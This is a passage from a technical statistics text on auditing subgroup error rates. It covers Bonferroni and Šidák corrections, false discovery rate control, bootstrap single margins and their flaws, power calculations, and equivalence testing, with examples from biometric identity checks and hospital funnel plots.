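| D | −0.81 points | 0.74 points | 0.95 points | 0.94 points |

C and D are both outside the ordinary 95% limits. Under either correction, only C stays outside, and only barely. If the auditor had left out the part-of-the-whole correction, C's Bonferroni margin would have been 3.75 points and no subgroup would have been flagged. A's lower limit is now below zero, so even zero errors among its 50 people would not count as unusual.

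The Bonferroni multiplier rises slowly with the number of subgroups, from 2.89 for 13 subgroups to 3.02 for 20 and 3.48 for 100. Many hospital funnel plots use 99.8% limits, which already correct for multiple comparisons. They are the Bonferroni limits for 25 subgroups, because 5% divided by 25 is 0.2%. A larger multiplier means that a subgroup needs more people to keep the same margin. If C were one of 20 subgroups, it would need about 950 people under Bonferroni to have the margin that 400 people give with ordinary 95% limits.

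The analysis of means, which already includes the part-of-the-whole correction, also adjusts for multiple comparisons. SAS's *The ANOM Procedure* sets one significance level for all the groups together and covers proportions as well as measurements. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for one-way designs with normal data* uses a Šidák-type multiplier for groups of unequal size.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

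Both corrections limit the chance of even one false flag. Pavlou and colleagues warn that Bonferroni may be too conservative when several hundred surgeons are compared, because making even one false positive unlikely reduces the power to find the real outliers. They suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) defines this rate as the expected share of false flags among all flags, counted as zero when there are no flags. The procedure starts with a p-value for each subgroup, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the subgroup's true rate equals the overall rate. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with q/G, the second with 2q/G and so on, where G is the number of subgroups and q is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. The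 analyst then finds the last p-value at or below its cut-off and flags that subgroup and every subgroup ranked before it.

Here is an invented audit of ten subgroups with q set at 5%. The four subgroups left out have p-values above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | At or below cut-off? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
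| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.030 | No | No |

The procedure flags four subgroups. It flags the third, even though that subgroup misses its own cut-off, because the fourth meets its cut-off. Ordinary 95% limits would flag five subgroups, and Bonferroni, which uses a cut-off of 0.005 for every p-value, would flag one.

The cut-offs rise because each extra flag allows a little more error. If the analyst flags every subgroup with a p-value of 0.02 or less, ten subgroups will produce at most 0.2 false flags on average. If four subgroups are flagged, that is 5% of the flags. On a funnel plot, a cut-off of 0.02 corresponds to 98% limits and a multiplier of 2.33, compared with 2.81 for Bonferroni.

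In the identity check, the p-values are about 0.010 for C, 0.032 for D, 0.15 for A and 0.17 for B. C is below its cut-off of 0.0125 and D is above its cut-off of 0.025, so the result is the same as under Bonferroni. The two methods seldom differ much with only a few subgroups.

Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two heart attack treatments in 421 patients, with 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. Nine of the 15 p-values were below 0.05. Three of those results, for allergic reactions and bleeding, remained significant under the Bonferroni correction. The new procedure added a fourth, a lower death rate with a p-value of 0.0095, which was one of the trial's main conclusions.

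If all subgroups have the same true error rate, then whenever any subgroup is flagged, 100% of the flags are false. This makes the false discovery rate equal to the family-wise error rate. The two rates can differ only when some subgroups really are unusual. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes that the tests of the unremarkable subgroups are independent of one another, so it doesn't cover an audit in which age bands and ethnic groups overlap.

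Which rate to control depends on what happens after a flag. Benjamini and Hochberg consider the family-wise rate important when a single false positive is likely to make the whole conclusion wrong. This applies to an auditor who will refuse a certificate if any subgroup is outside the limits. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the false discovery rate for screening, where flags are followed up and the main danger is that too many false leads will burden the follow-up. They also recommend it when each subgroup gets its own decision. Most uses of a band around an overall rate are screening in this sense, so the false discovery rate seems the better choice for them.

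Jones, Ohlssen and Spiegelhalter applied Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to hospital comparisons in 2008, in *Use of the False Discovery Rate When Comparing Multiple Healthcare Providers*. They tested each provider against a common mean and then applied the procedure to the p-values. Jones and Spiegelhalter later explained when such a correction is necessary, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*. Analysts might be able to ignore multiple testing if they only describe each provider's rate, but they must account for it, "if only informally", when they state how confident anyone can be that particular providers are unusual.

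*Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units* (Solomon, Kasza and Moran, 2014) shows all three kinds of limits on one funnel plot of death rates in 144 units, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The ordinary 95% limits flagged 15 units, nine with high mortality and six with low, when about seven would be expected by chance alone. Limits that held the false discovery rate at 5% flagged seven units, all with high mortality, and the Bonferroni limits were stricter still. These corrections account only for chance. One of the seven units had recorded only 3.2% of its patients as ventilated, against 32.4% in comparable units, and Solomon and colleagues thought incomplete records might be the reason.

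A practical drawback of controlling the false discovery rate is that the cut-off depends on everyone's data. A hospital can gain or lose a flag because other hospitals' results changed, even if its own did not. Spiegelhalter and colleagues faced this problem while designing a surveillance system for England's health regulator that could follow about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 trusts. They expected many real problems among some 200,000 series, so they saw no point in trying to prevent every false positive. They first controlled the false discovery rate, but found the moving threshold hard to justify to a general audience. Keeping that rate below 10% had usually led to a cut-off near p = 0.001, so they fixed it there. People then checked the alerts. Of the 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator took up 42 with the trust concerned.

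### A single margin from resampled people

The limits so far differ from one subgroup to the next. Schuckers and colleagues wanted something that decision-makers without statistical training could grasp at once, and in 2022 they proposed one margin of error, M, for every subgroup. The method calculates M by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the sample from itself many times to see how much the results vary:

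1. Calculate the overall false non-match rate and the rate of each subgroup.
2. Within each subgroup, draw as many people as it contains, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Each person brings along all of their attempts.
3. Calculate each subgroup's rate in the new sample and its distance from that subgroup's original rate. Record only the largest distance, ignoring its sign.
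4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (the paper suggests more than 500).
5. Take a high percentile of the recorded distances as M, and flag every subgroup whose original rate is outside the overall rate ± M.

Each distance is measured from the subgroup's own rate, so the distances show how far sampling alone moves subgroup rates. Taking the largest distance accounts for multiple testing, because if the largest of 20 is within M, so are the other 19. Drawing people instead of attempts accounts for repeated attempts, because someone who failed three times out of four contributes all three failures whenever they are drawn. The design effect therefore needs no separate calculation.

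The same paper describes a bootstrap test that gives one p-value for the hypothesis that all the subgroups have the same rate. Because it is a single test, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. An ordinary chi-squared test of the same hypothesis gives a p-value of about 0.015 for the identity check, which is fairly strong evidence that A, B, C and D do not all have the same true rate. But neither test identifies which subgroups are unusual, and Schuckers and colleagues considered their bootstrap test hard to explain to a broad audience.

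The 2022 method draws from each subgroup separately, which assumes that nobody belongs to two. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, removed that restriction by drawing from the whole sample at once and keeping each person's age, race and gender labels with their results. If a 70-year-old woman with three errors is drawn twice, six errors are added to both the total for women and the total for her age group. The rates of overlapping subgroups then rise and fall together in the new samples as much as they would in real ones. This avoids the difficulty that Bender and Lange described, because the analyst doesn't have to specify how the tests are correlated. Drawing 5,000 new samples from a sample of 13,160 people took less than a minute on a laptop.

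The 2023 paper allows either one margin for all categories or a separate margin for each demographic, such as age. It also has a ratio version, prompted by the possibility, raised in a draft international standard, of judging biometric systems by ratios. In this version, step 3 compares each redrawn rate with the original by dividing the larger of the two by the smaller. R is a high percentile of the largest ratios, and the band runs from the centre divided by R to the centre times R. The centre is the geometric mean of the subgroup rates, weighted by size, which is 9.8% for the identity check.

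Ratios are appealing when errors are rare, since a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number of people turned away, but they are also least stable then, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. Subgroup B had six errors, and a redrawn sample will quite often contain only two, which gives a ratio of three. A sample with no errors would give an infinite ratio, so the paper's simulations substitute a small positive rate. In the identity check, the 95th percentile of the largest ratio is about 3, mostly because of B. The band would run from about 3% to 29%, which is too wide to be useful.

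### Problems with the single margin

Neither paper reports the checks that follow. They are new calculations on the invented identity check, with one attempt per person.

The smaller problem is the percentile. For a 95% interval, both papers take the 97.5th percentile of the recorded distances, but it should be the 95th. The distances have no signs, so large deviations in both directions fall in the same upper tail, and using the 97.5th percentile sets the target family-wise error rate at 2.5% instead of 5%. It would be correct for signed distances, which would leave 2.5% in each tail. Similarly, the 2022 paper describes a margin at the 95th percentile as covering a subgroup with a probability of "at least 90%", when it should cover all the subgroups together about 95% of the time. The mistake is conservative and its effect is modest. For four subgroups of 400 people at a 10% error rate,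 M would be 4.1 points instead of 3.7.

Unequal subgroup sizes cause a bigger problem. The largest distance in a redrawn sample nearly always comes from the smallest subgroup, because its rate varies most. Suppose A, B, C and D had all shown a rate of exactly 10%. By the normal approximation, M would be about 9.6 points, and it would depend almost entirely on A, which has 50 people. That margin would be reasonable for A but far too wide for the others. C's rate would have to be almost 12 points above everyone else's to be flagged. D's would have to be more than 37 points above, because D makes up most of the sample and pulls the overall rate towards its own.

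Adding a fifth subgroup of 20 people, also with a 10% error rate, would make this worse by raising M from 9.6 to about 15 points for every subgroup. Whether the system passed for D's 1,600 users would then depend on whether the auditor reported those 20 people separately. The 2023 paper notes that the variation within a demographic depends on its group with the fewest comparisons, but it does not adjust the method to account for this.

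The method also calculates each subgroup's standard error from the subgroup's own rate, not the overall rate. A's observed 16% has a larger standard error than 10% would, which raises M in the actual identity check to about 12 points. The band then stretches from below zero to 22%, and no subgroup is flagged, even though C is outside its Bonferroni limits. A high error rate in a small subgroup therefore makes every subgroup harder to flag, including that one. A low rate has the opposite effect. If the other three subgroups stayed at 10%, A would need about 13 errors among its 50 people to be flagged as high, but would be flagged as low if it had only one. At a true rate of 10%, A would have about a 0.1% chance of being flagged as high and a 3.4% chance of being flagged as low. This is a problem for an audit meant to protect people from being wrongly rejected, because detecting high error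 rates matters more than detecting low ones.

M depends on how few people there were in the smallest subgroup, not on how large a gap matters to users. A constant width could be defended as fair, because a gap of three points matters as much to the users in a small subgroup as to those in a large one. That is a good reason to decide in advance how large a gap matters and to ignore smaller ones, but not a reason to use M as the cutoff. When the subgroups are about the same size, the objection to a single margin mostly disappears, and using one is a convenient simplification.

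### Standardising the deviations first

The remedy is to divide each distance by its own standard error before looking for the largest. A distance of eight points is about two standard errors for A and more than 20 for D. On this scale, every subgroup has a similar chance of having the largest distance.

The analyst can resample as in the 2023 paper, drawing whole people with all their labels. In each new sample, the analyst calculates every subgroup's gap from that sample's overall rate, subtracts the original gap, and divides by the standard deviation of that subgroup's gap across all the samples, which puts the subgroups on a common scale. The analyst then records the largest absolute value across subgroups in each sample. The 95th percentile of these values replaces 1.96 as the multiplier. Each subgroup's margin is this multiplier times its standard error at the overall rate, including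 the design effect and the part-of-the-whole correction. The limits again depend on subgroup size and form a funnel.

For the identity check, this multiplier is about 2.45 under the normal approximation. That is slightly below Šidák's 2.49 because C and D together make up most of the sample and their gaps tend to move in opposite directions. The table compares the two kinds of margin when every true rate is 10%. M is also calculated at that rate, an assumption that favors the single margin.

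| Subgroup | Single margin | Chance of a false flag | Standardised margin | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6 points | 2.2% | 10.3 points | 1.4% |
| B | 9.6 points | 0.1% | 7.2 points | 1.4% |
| C | 9.6 points | Almost 0% | 3.3 points | 1.4% |
| D | 9.6 points | Almost 0% | 0.9 points | 1.4% |
| Any subgroup | | 2.3% | | 5% |

With the single margin, about 95% of the false flags would fall on A. Standardised margins spread the risk of a false flag evenly, and the limits for C and D are narrow enough to detect a gap. C's gap of 3.5 points exceeds its margin of 3.3, so C is flagged. Adding the subgroup of 20 people would raise the multiplier by only about 3%, which would hardly affect the other four.

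This version still needs care with very small subgroups. A subgroup with no errors shows no variation in the redrawn samples, so its standardised gap means little. Exact binomial limits, calculated with Bonferroni's or Šidák's smaller probability instead of 5%, are safer for such a subgroup. The auditor also has to publish a funnel plot or a column of margins instead of the single number that made the original method attractive. If the auditor doesn't need a single number and the subgroups barely overlap, the Šidák limits give almost the same answer without resampling.

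### What counts as one family

Every method above needs a value for G, and more than one choice is usually defensible. The 13 gender, ethnic and age categories could be one family of 13 or three separate families. With a 5% family-wise rate in each of three families, the chance of at least one false flag overall is up to 15%. Schuckers and colleagues (2023) ask practitioners to choose between joint and separate margins before they start, because the two can give different results and using both undermines control of the error rate. Combining categories increases G much faster, since three genders, four ethnic groups and six age bands give 72 combinations.

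The number of comparisons also grows with the number of error types, systems and repeat tests. An identity check can wrongly reject a genuine user or wrongly accept an impostor, so 13 subgroups need 26 comparisons. A buyer who tests five competing systems makes 130, and repeating the tests every month for a year brings the total to 1,560. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,560 needs a multiplier of about 4.16, which would widen C's margin from 2.65 to 5.6 points. Hardly anyone would want a margin that wide, but ignoring the repetition is also risky. Over 12 independent monthly releases, a subgroup with nothing wrong has a 46% chance of at least one false flag with 95% limits, compared with 2.4% with 99.8% limits.

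The trial that Benjamini and Hochberg analyzed shows how the choice of family can change the results. They counted four families of comparisons: 11 of the patients at the start, eight of whether the blocked artery had opened, six of whether it had closed again, and 15 of later events. They corrected only within the last family. If they had treated all 40 comparisons as one family, two of those 15 results would have been significant after a Bonferroni correction instead of three.

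A workable rule is to put comparisons in the same family when a false flag on any of them would lead to the same wrong decision. If a buyer will reject a system because any subgroup fails on either error rate, the family is all 26 comparisons for that system. Comparisons for another company's product belong in a separate family, unless the buyer is drawing a conclusion about the whole market. If an engineer looks into each flag separately, no single decision depends on the whole set, and the false discovery rate across the engineer's queue is a better guide than the family-wise error rate. The auditor should make these choices before seeing the results and publish the number of comparisons, so that readers who disagree can apply a different correction.

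The false discovery rate cut-off is less sensitive than Bonferroni's to the size of the family, but it can still change when more tests are added. Suppose that the invented audit of ten subgroups had a second error rate with the same ten p-values. In the combined list of 20, the cut-off would still be 0.02, whereas Bonferroni's would halve to 0.0025. But if all ten subgroups had very small p-values on the second error rate, the subgroup with a p-value of 0.036 on the first would now be flagged, even though its results on the first had not changed, because the cut-off for the fifteenth of 20 is 0.0375. Adding an error rate with many real problems to the list therefore makes false flags more likely on an error rate with few.

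Repeated releases can also help if each one tests new people. An auditor can screen 13 subgroups with ordinary 95% limits, then collect fresh data only for those that fall outside the limits. A subgroup with no real difference has a 5% chance of being flagged the first time and a 2.5% chance of being flagged again in the same direction, or 0.125% for both. The chance that this happens to any of the 13 subgroups is about 1.6%, lower than with Bonferroni limits on the first sample alone. The first round misses fewer real differences than it would with the wider Bonferroni limits, although the second round may miss some of those the first one found.

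## Calculations and simulations: how the limits behave when the truth is known

In a calculation or simulation, the analyst chooses the subgroups' true error rates and so can count both the false flags and the real differences that were missed. This isn't possible in a real audit because the true rates are unknown.

### How often an average hospital crosses the limits

Hospital funnel plots often show the standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected for patients like the hospital's own. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, calculated how often a hospital with exactly average mortality would cross each of three kinds of limit. They used the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events and is closely related to the binomial, for expected numbers of deaths from 1 to 10,000.

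Wald limits use the normal approximation, which for 95% limits is the expected number plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. Some analysts instead use the "exact" confidence interval around the expected number. Prediction limits come straight from the Poisson probabilities and keep the chance of a false flag at or below 2.5% on each side. For a hospital that expects ten deaths, the three work out as follows:

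| Limits | Flagged as low | Chance | Flagged as high | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 3 deaths or fewer | 1.0% | 17 or more | 2.7% |
| "Exact" confidence interval | 4 or fewer | 2.9% | 19 or more | 0.7% |
| Prediction | 3 or fewer | 1.0% | 18 or more | 1.4% |

Seaton and Manktelow found the same pattern across the whole range. These are their median chances of crossing each 95% limit, which should be 2.5%:

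| Expected deaths | Wald, upper | "Exact", upper | Prediction, upper | Wald, lower | "Exact", lower | Prediction, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3.01% | 1.21% | 2.01% | 1.84% | 3.25% | 1.86% |
| 50–100 | 2.80% | 1.66% | 2.20% | 2.16% | 2.87% | 2.15% |
| 100–500 | 2.66% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 2.33% | 2.67% | 2.33% |
| 500–1,000 | 2.60% | 2.20% | 2.40% | 2.40% | 2.61% | 2.39% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 2.54% | 2.38% | 2.46% | 2.46% | 2.54% | 2.46% |

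With 50 or fewer expected deaths, the "exact" interval flags average hospitals as unusually good almost three times as often as it flags them as unusually bad. The interval is calculated correctly, but it treats the expected number as an observed count instead of a known average. The worst case is a hospital with one expected death. The lower limit is then just above zero, so the interval flags the hospital as unusually good if it has no deaths, which happens 37% of the time.

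The outer limits have larger relative errors. An average hospital should cross the upper 99.8% limit 0.1% of the time, but with 50 or fewer expected deaths the median probability is 0.21% for Wald limits and 0.02% for the "exact" interval. Seaton and Manktelow recommend prediction limits, because the analyst can fix their properties in advance, and advise against basing funnel plots on confidence intervals.

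They also want both limits to have the same properties, and they criticise Forni and Gini's software for flagging high rates more readily than low ones. In an audit of wrongly rejected customers, an auditor could sensibly choose a band that is more likely to flag high error rates, provided the choice is deliberate and the auditor reports it.

Because deaths are counted in whole numbers, there is more than one way to set prediction limits. Manktelow and Seaton calculated the chance of a false flag under three methods. With ten or fewer expected deaths, the median chance of crossing the upper limit was 1.6% under the strictest method, 2.3% under the middle one and 3.8% under the loosest. They also tried the methods on deaths after children's heart surgery in Oxford, where each type of operation had fewer than two expected deaths. The strictest and middle methods flagged one type of operation,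 and the loosest flagged four. One more death in each of the three types flagged only by the loosest method would have put them outside the limits under every method.

Errors in an identity check behave much like deaths. At an overall rate of 10%, the expected numbers of errors in subgroups A, B and C are 5, 10 and 40, so all three subgroups belong in the first row of the table.

### What makes the single margin wide

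Schuckers and colleagues tested their single margin, M, by simulation in 2022. They used 3 to 30 subgroups of 100 to 800 people each, with 2 to 10 attempts per person, error rates from 2.5% to 20% and within-person correlations from 0.05 to 0.45. They generated 1,000 sets of results for each of the 4,000 combinations.

The number of people per subgroup affected M most, followed by the error rate, the number of attempts and the correlation. M also grew with the number of subgroups, though more slowly beyond ten. The formula for the standard error, combined with a Šidák-type multiplier, predicts the same order. In this table each factor moves across its simulated range while the others stay at 400 people, a 10% error rate, two attempts and a correlation of 0.05:

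| Factor | Range | Predicted effect on M |
|---|---|---|
| People per subgroup | 100 to 800 | Divides it by 2.8 |
| Error rate | 2.5% to 20% | Multiplies it by 2.6 |
| Attempts per person | 2 to 10 | Divides it by 1.9 |
| Number of subgroups | 3 to 30 | Multiplies it by 1.3 |
| Correlation | 0.05 to 0.45 | Multiplies it by 1.2 |

The order depends partly on these settings. If everyone made ten attempts instead of two, the same rise in correlation would multiply M by 1.9. Schuckers and colleagues write in one place that M falls as the correlation rises and in another that it grows. The formula supports the claim that it grows.

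The small effect of the number of subgroups is a little misleading, because each new subgroup in this simulation added more people to the sample. An auditor usually divides a fixed sample. Splitting it into 30 subgroups instead of 3 leaves a tenth as many people in each and makes M about four times as wide.

### Additive and ratio margins compared

The 2023 simulation by Schuckers and colleagues held the total number of people fixed at 400, 800 or 1,200. It randomly assigned each person to one of three categories on one demographic, one of four on a second and one of six on a third, which gives 13 overlapping subgroups. The table shows the average 95th-percentile margins when each person makes ten attempts, the correlation is 0.2 and the true error rate is 2.5% in every category. The last column shows R, the ratio version.

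| People | M, 3 categories | M, 4 categories | M, 6 categories | M, all 13 | R, all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.77 points | 2.21 points | 3.03 points | 3.09 points | 308 |
| 800 | 1.23 points | 1.51 points | 2.04 points | 2.07 points | 3.58 |
| 1,200 | 0.99 points | 1.21 points | 1.62 points | 1.64 points | 2.57 |

The margin for all 13 subgroups is hardly wider than the margin for the six-category demographic alone. Those six categories are the smallest subgroups and again largely determine the margin, so the other seven subgroups get a margin suited to subgroups half or two-thirds their size.

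The first entry is easy to check by hand. With 400 people in three categories, each category has about 133 people and 1,333 attempts. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the standard error is

√(0.025 × 0.975 × 2.8/1,333) = 0.0072, or 0.72 points

The Šidák multiplier for three subgroups is 2.39, which gives a margin of 1.71 points, compared with 1.77 in the simulation. The match is worse when categories are small. For six categories, the formula gives 2.66 points with 400 people (3.03 in the simulation) and 1.54 points with 1,200 people (1.62 in the simulation). With a total of 400, each category has only about 67 people, a few of whom account for most of the errors, so the normal curve fits poorly.

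With 400 people and 4,000 attempts, the margin is 3.09 points, which is larger than the overall error rate. The band runs from below zero to 5.6%, so no category can be flagged for a low rate, and a category whose true rate is double the overall rate will stay inside more often than not. With 1,200 people, the band runs from 0.9% to 4.1%, and a category with double the overall rate would usually fall outside.

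The ratio version gives a band from about 1.0% to 6.4% with 1,200 people, and from 0.7% to 9.0% with 800. With 400 people its upper limit is 770%, which is impossible for an error rate. The limit jumps because some redrawn samples have a category with no errors, and the R of 308 that produces it depends heavily on the small positive rate that the simulation substitutes for zero. As errors become rarer, M shrinks but R grows, so an auditor who wants to report ratios, perhaps because a standard requires them, needs the largest samples for the systems with the lowest error rates.

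Resampling has a further weakness when errors are rare. Fogliato and colleagues simulated face verification with 50 people and five images of each, and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true false rejection rate. When that rate was close to zero, intervals from every bootstrap method they tried contained it far less than 95% of the time, while Wilson intervals adjusted for repeated use of the same people stayed close to 95%. M probably has the same problem as the bootstrap, because a subgroup with no errors adds nothing to the margin.

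In both simulations, Schuckers and colleagues gave every subgroup the same true rate and measured only the width of the margin, so the results provide no direct evidence of how often the method would flag a subgroup whose true rate was different.

### How many people it takes to detect a difference

The probability of catching a real difference of a stated size is the power of the test, and for size-dependent limits it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the overall rate is 10%, the analyst treats it as known, and one subgroup's true rate is 15%. In percentage points, the upper 95% limit is again 1.96 × 30/√n above the overall rate. The subgroup's observed rate varies around 15% with a standard error of 35.7/√n, since √(0.15 × 0.85) is 0.357. For an 80% chance of a flag, the limit has to be 0.84 of these standard errors below 15%. The five-point gap must therefore cover both distances:

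5 = (1.96 × 30 + 0.84 × 35.7)/√n

This gives √n ≈ 17.8, or about 316 people. With limits at three standard errors, 3 replaces 1.96 and the answer is about 577. In general, for an overall rate p and a true subgroup rate p₁,

n = [(z√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p)]²

| True rate of the subgroup | People needed, 95% limits | People needed, three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7,250 | 13,530 |
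| 12% | 1,860 | 3,440 |
| 15% | 316 | 577 |
| 20% | 86 | 153 |

Several of the earlier complications change these sample sizes. Bonferroni limits for 13 subgroups would raise the required 316 people to about 545. With four attempts per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect of 1.9 raises the requirement from 316 independent attempts to 600 correlated ones, which 150 people could supply. A subgroup with a true rate of 5% would require only about 240 people, because observed rates vary less when the true rate is low.

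The rarer the errors, the larger a subgroup must be for the limits to detect an unusual rate. If the overall rate is 1% and the subgroup's true rate is 1.5%, the subgroup needs about 3,540 people, eleven times as many as when the rates are 10% and 15%. The expected number of errors at the overall rate is similar in both cases, at 35 and 32. As a rough guide, a subgroup needs enough people for 30 to 35 expected errors before 95% limits will usually catch a rate 1.5 times the overall rate.

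Here is the chance of a flag for three subgroups in the identity check if their true rate were 15%, using binomial probabilities:

| Subgroup | People | 95% limits | Three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 21% | 6% |
| B | 100 | 43% | 11% |
| C | 400 | 88% | 58% |

A would need a true rate of about 24% to have an 80% chance of being flagged at the 95% limits. D is missing because the assumption of a known overall rate doesn't hold for it. D makes up 74% of the sample, so if its true rate were 15%, the overall rate would be at least 11% even if the other subgroups had no errors.

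### Power in hospital comparisons

In *What is the probability of detecting poorly performing hospitals using funnel plots?*, Seaton, Barker and colleagues (2013) calculated how likely a funnel plot is to flag a hospital at different true mortality ratios. They warned that a poorly performing hospital with few expected deaths will probably not be flagged, and that a large hospital may be flagged for a difference of little or no clinical importance.

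De Graaff, Hendriks and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery*, applied such calculations to liver and pancreas operations in the Netherlands. One of their outcomes, major complications after smaller liver operations, has a national rate of 9.8%, close to the identity check's 10%. These are the increases that a 95% funnel plot would catch four times in five:

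| Operations at the hospital | Major complications (national rate 9.8%) | Deaths (national rate 0.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.0 points | 13.9 points |
| 40 | 16.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 6.6 points | 2.5 points |

The formula above gives 6.3 points for complications at 200 operations, so the two calculations nearly agree. Dutch hospitals must perform at least 20 liver resections a year. A hospital with 40 of these smaller operations over two years would need a true death rate of 8.6%, about 14 times the national rate, before it would usually fall outside the plot's limits. De Graaff and colleagues concluded that deaths are too rare for comparing these hospitals, and preferred more common outcomes, such as major complications or a combined measure of whether everything went well.

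They sometimes describe these figures as the rates at which a hospital would be marked as an outlier, which is easy to misread. The figures are the true rates at which the plot would usually flag a hospital, but a lower observed rate can be enough to flag it. For example, two deaths in 40 operations, or 5%, would be outside exact 95% limits around an overall rate of 0.6%.

Simulations with planted outliers give a less optimistic picture than the formula. *Accuracy of site benchmarking in clinical quality registries of varying size* (Hansen, Pourghaderi and colleagues, 2025) simulated registries of 5 to 250 hospitals. About 5% of the hospitals were true outliers, with roughly double the usual rate of the outcome, and the study tested whether exact binomial 95% limits flagged the right ones. For a yes-or-no flag, its accuracy score is the average of the share of true outliers that are flagged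 and the share of ordinary hospitals that are not. Flagging at random would score 50%.

With 20 patients per hospital and an outcome that affects 5% of them, the score was about 55%. It rose with the number of patients and levelled off between 80% and 90% once each hospital had 100 to 150 outcome events. That requires at least 2,000 patients per hospital if the outcome rate is 5%, and about 250 if it is 40%. The number of hospitals in the registry made little difference.

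The formula implies that detecting a doubled rate with 80% power takes only about nine expected events. Detection was harder in the simulations by Hansen and colleagues because the hospitals varied in size, so many were much smaller than the average, and because there were random differences between patients, doctors and hospitals besides the planted ones. Real data contain such differences too, so an auditor should treat the formula's sample sizes as minimums.

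Excluding small hospitals did not help. When the average hospital had 250 patients, excluding those with fewer than 150 lowered the accuracy score by more than ten points, because an excluded hospital cannot be flagged even if its results are truly poor. Changing the statistical method may not help either. *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals*, a simulation study based on Norwegian hospitals, found that every method it compared had very low power for small hospitals.

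### Showing that a subgroup is close enough to the rest

A subgroup inside the limits may have the same true rate as everyone else, or it may have too few people for a difference to show. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit's output looks the same in both cases. They built synthetic patient data for 16 diseases and grouped the patients in 15 ways, for example by insurance or income. The number of diseases in which a grouping showed a significant disparity was only loosely related to the size of the disparity, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each disparity by the smallest one the test could detect.

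Schuckers and colleagues (2023) define fairness as the absence of statistically detectable differences between categories. Under that definition, a company can make its product count as fairer by testing fewer people. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023), a paper on comparing psychological tests across populations, similarly notes that significance testing may give developers an incentive to use smaller samples or less precise measurements. It proposes equivalence testing instead.

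An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The auditor chooses a tolerance, the largest acceptable difference, and then tries to disprove the hypothesis that the true difference is larger. *Suitability Filter* (2025), a paper on checking classifiers after deployment, sets out the hypothesis this way. Lack of data now counts against the system, because a small sample cannot rule out a large difference.

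In practice the auditor calculates a confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it is within the tolerance. For a test at the 5% level, this is a 90% interval. The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the tolerance, and each leaves 5% in one tail. For the identity check, with a tolerance of five points either way and intervals based on each subgroup's own rate:

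| Subgroup | Gap from everyone else | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6.1 points | −2.5 to +14.7 | No |
| B | −4.2 points | −8.3 to −0.1 | No |
| C | +4.3 points | +1.3 to +7.3 | No |
| D | −3.2 points | −5.8 to −0.6 | No |

No subgroup passes, not even A and B, which were inside every version of the band. A could hardly have passed with 50 people, because its interval would have extended about seven points either way even if its observed rate had been exactly 10%. With a tolerance of six points, D would pass even though it was outside the corrected 95% band, because its rate can be detectably lower than everyone else's and still be close enough for the purpose. An equivalence test therefore also addresses the concern Seaton and colleagues had about large hospitals.

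Showing that a gap is small takes sample sizes similar to those for detecting a difference. If a subgroup's true rate is exactly 10% and the overall rate is known, about 310 people give an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under five points. Showing that it is under two points takes about 1,930 people, and under one point about 7,700.

In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) evaluated their own company's product, which helps American health insurers decide whether to approve treatment in advance. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases, counted each disagreement as an error, and set a tolerance of five points. They used 95% intervals, which are stricter than 90% intervals. For most demographics the interval was within the tolerance. The gap between white and non-white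 patients was also small, but few records stated race and the interval was wide, so they reported the result as inconclusive. A conventional test would have found no significant difference there, which a careless reader could have taken as a pass.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for a detector's accuracy on different groups of speakers. The 99% interval for the difference between two groups must lie within two points of zero. At 90% accuracy, that takes almost 3,000 independent samples per group even if the observed accuracies are identical. A pass is good evidence that the difference is under two points, but a difference of one point could remain, so the paper's description of a pass as "a genuine absence of group-dependent effects" is too strong.

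Whether a difference counts as equivalent to zero depends on the tolerance. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment, tested whether the AI system's error rate changed how much applicants valued five safeguards, such as a right of appeal. The change was equivalent to zero for four of the five safeguards with the preregistered tolerance of five points, but for only two with a tolerance of three points. In an audit, a tolerance of five points would accept a subgroup with almost 1.5 times the overall error rate if that rate is 10%, and almost six times if it is 1%. An auditor should therefore choose the tolerance before testing and take the overall error rate into account.

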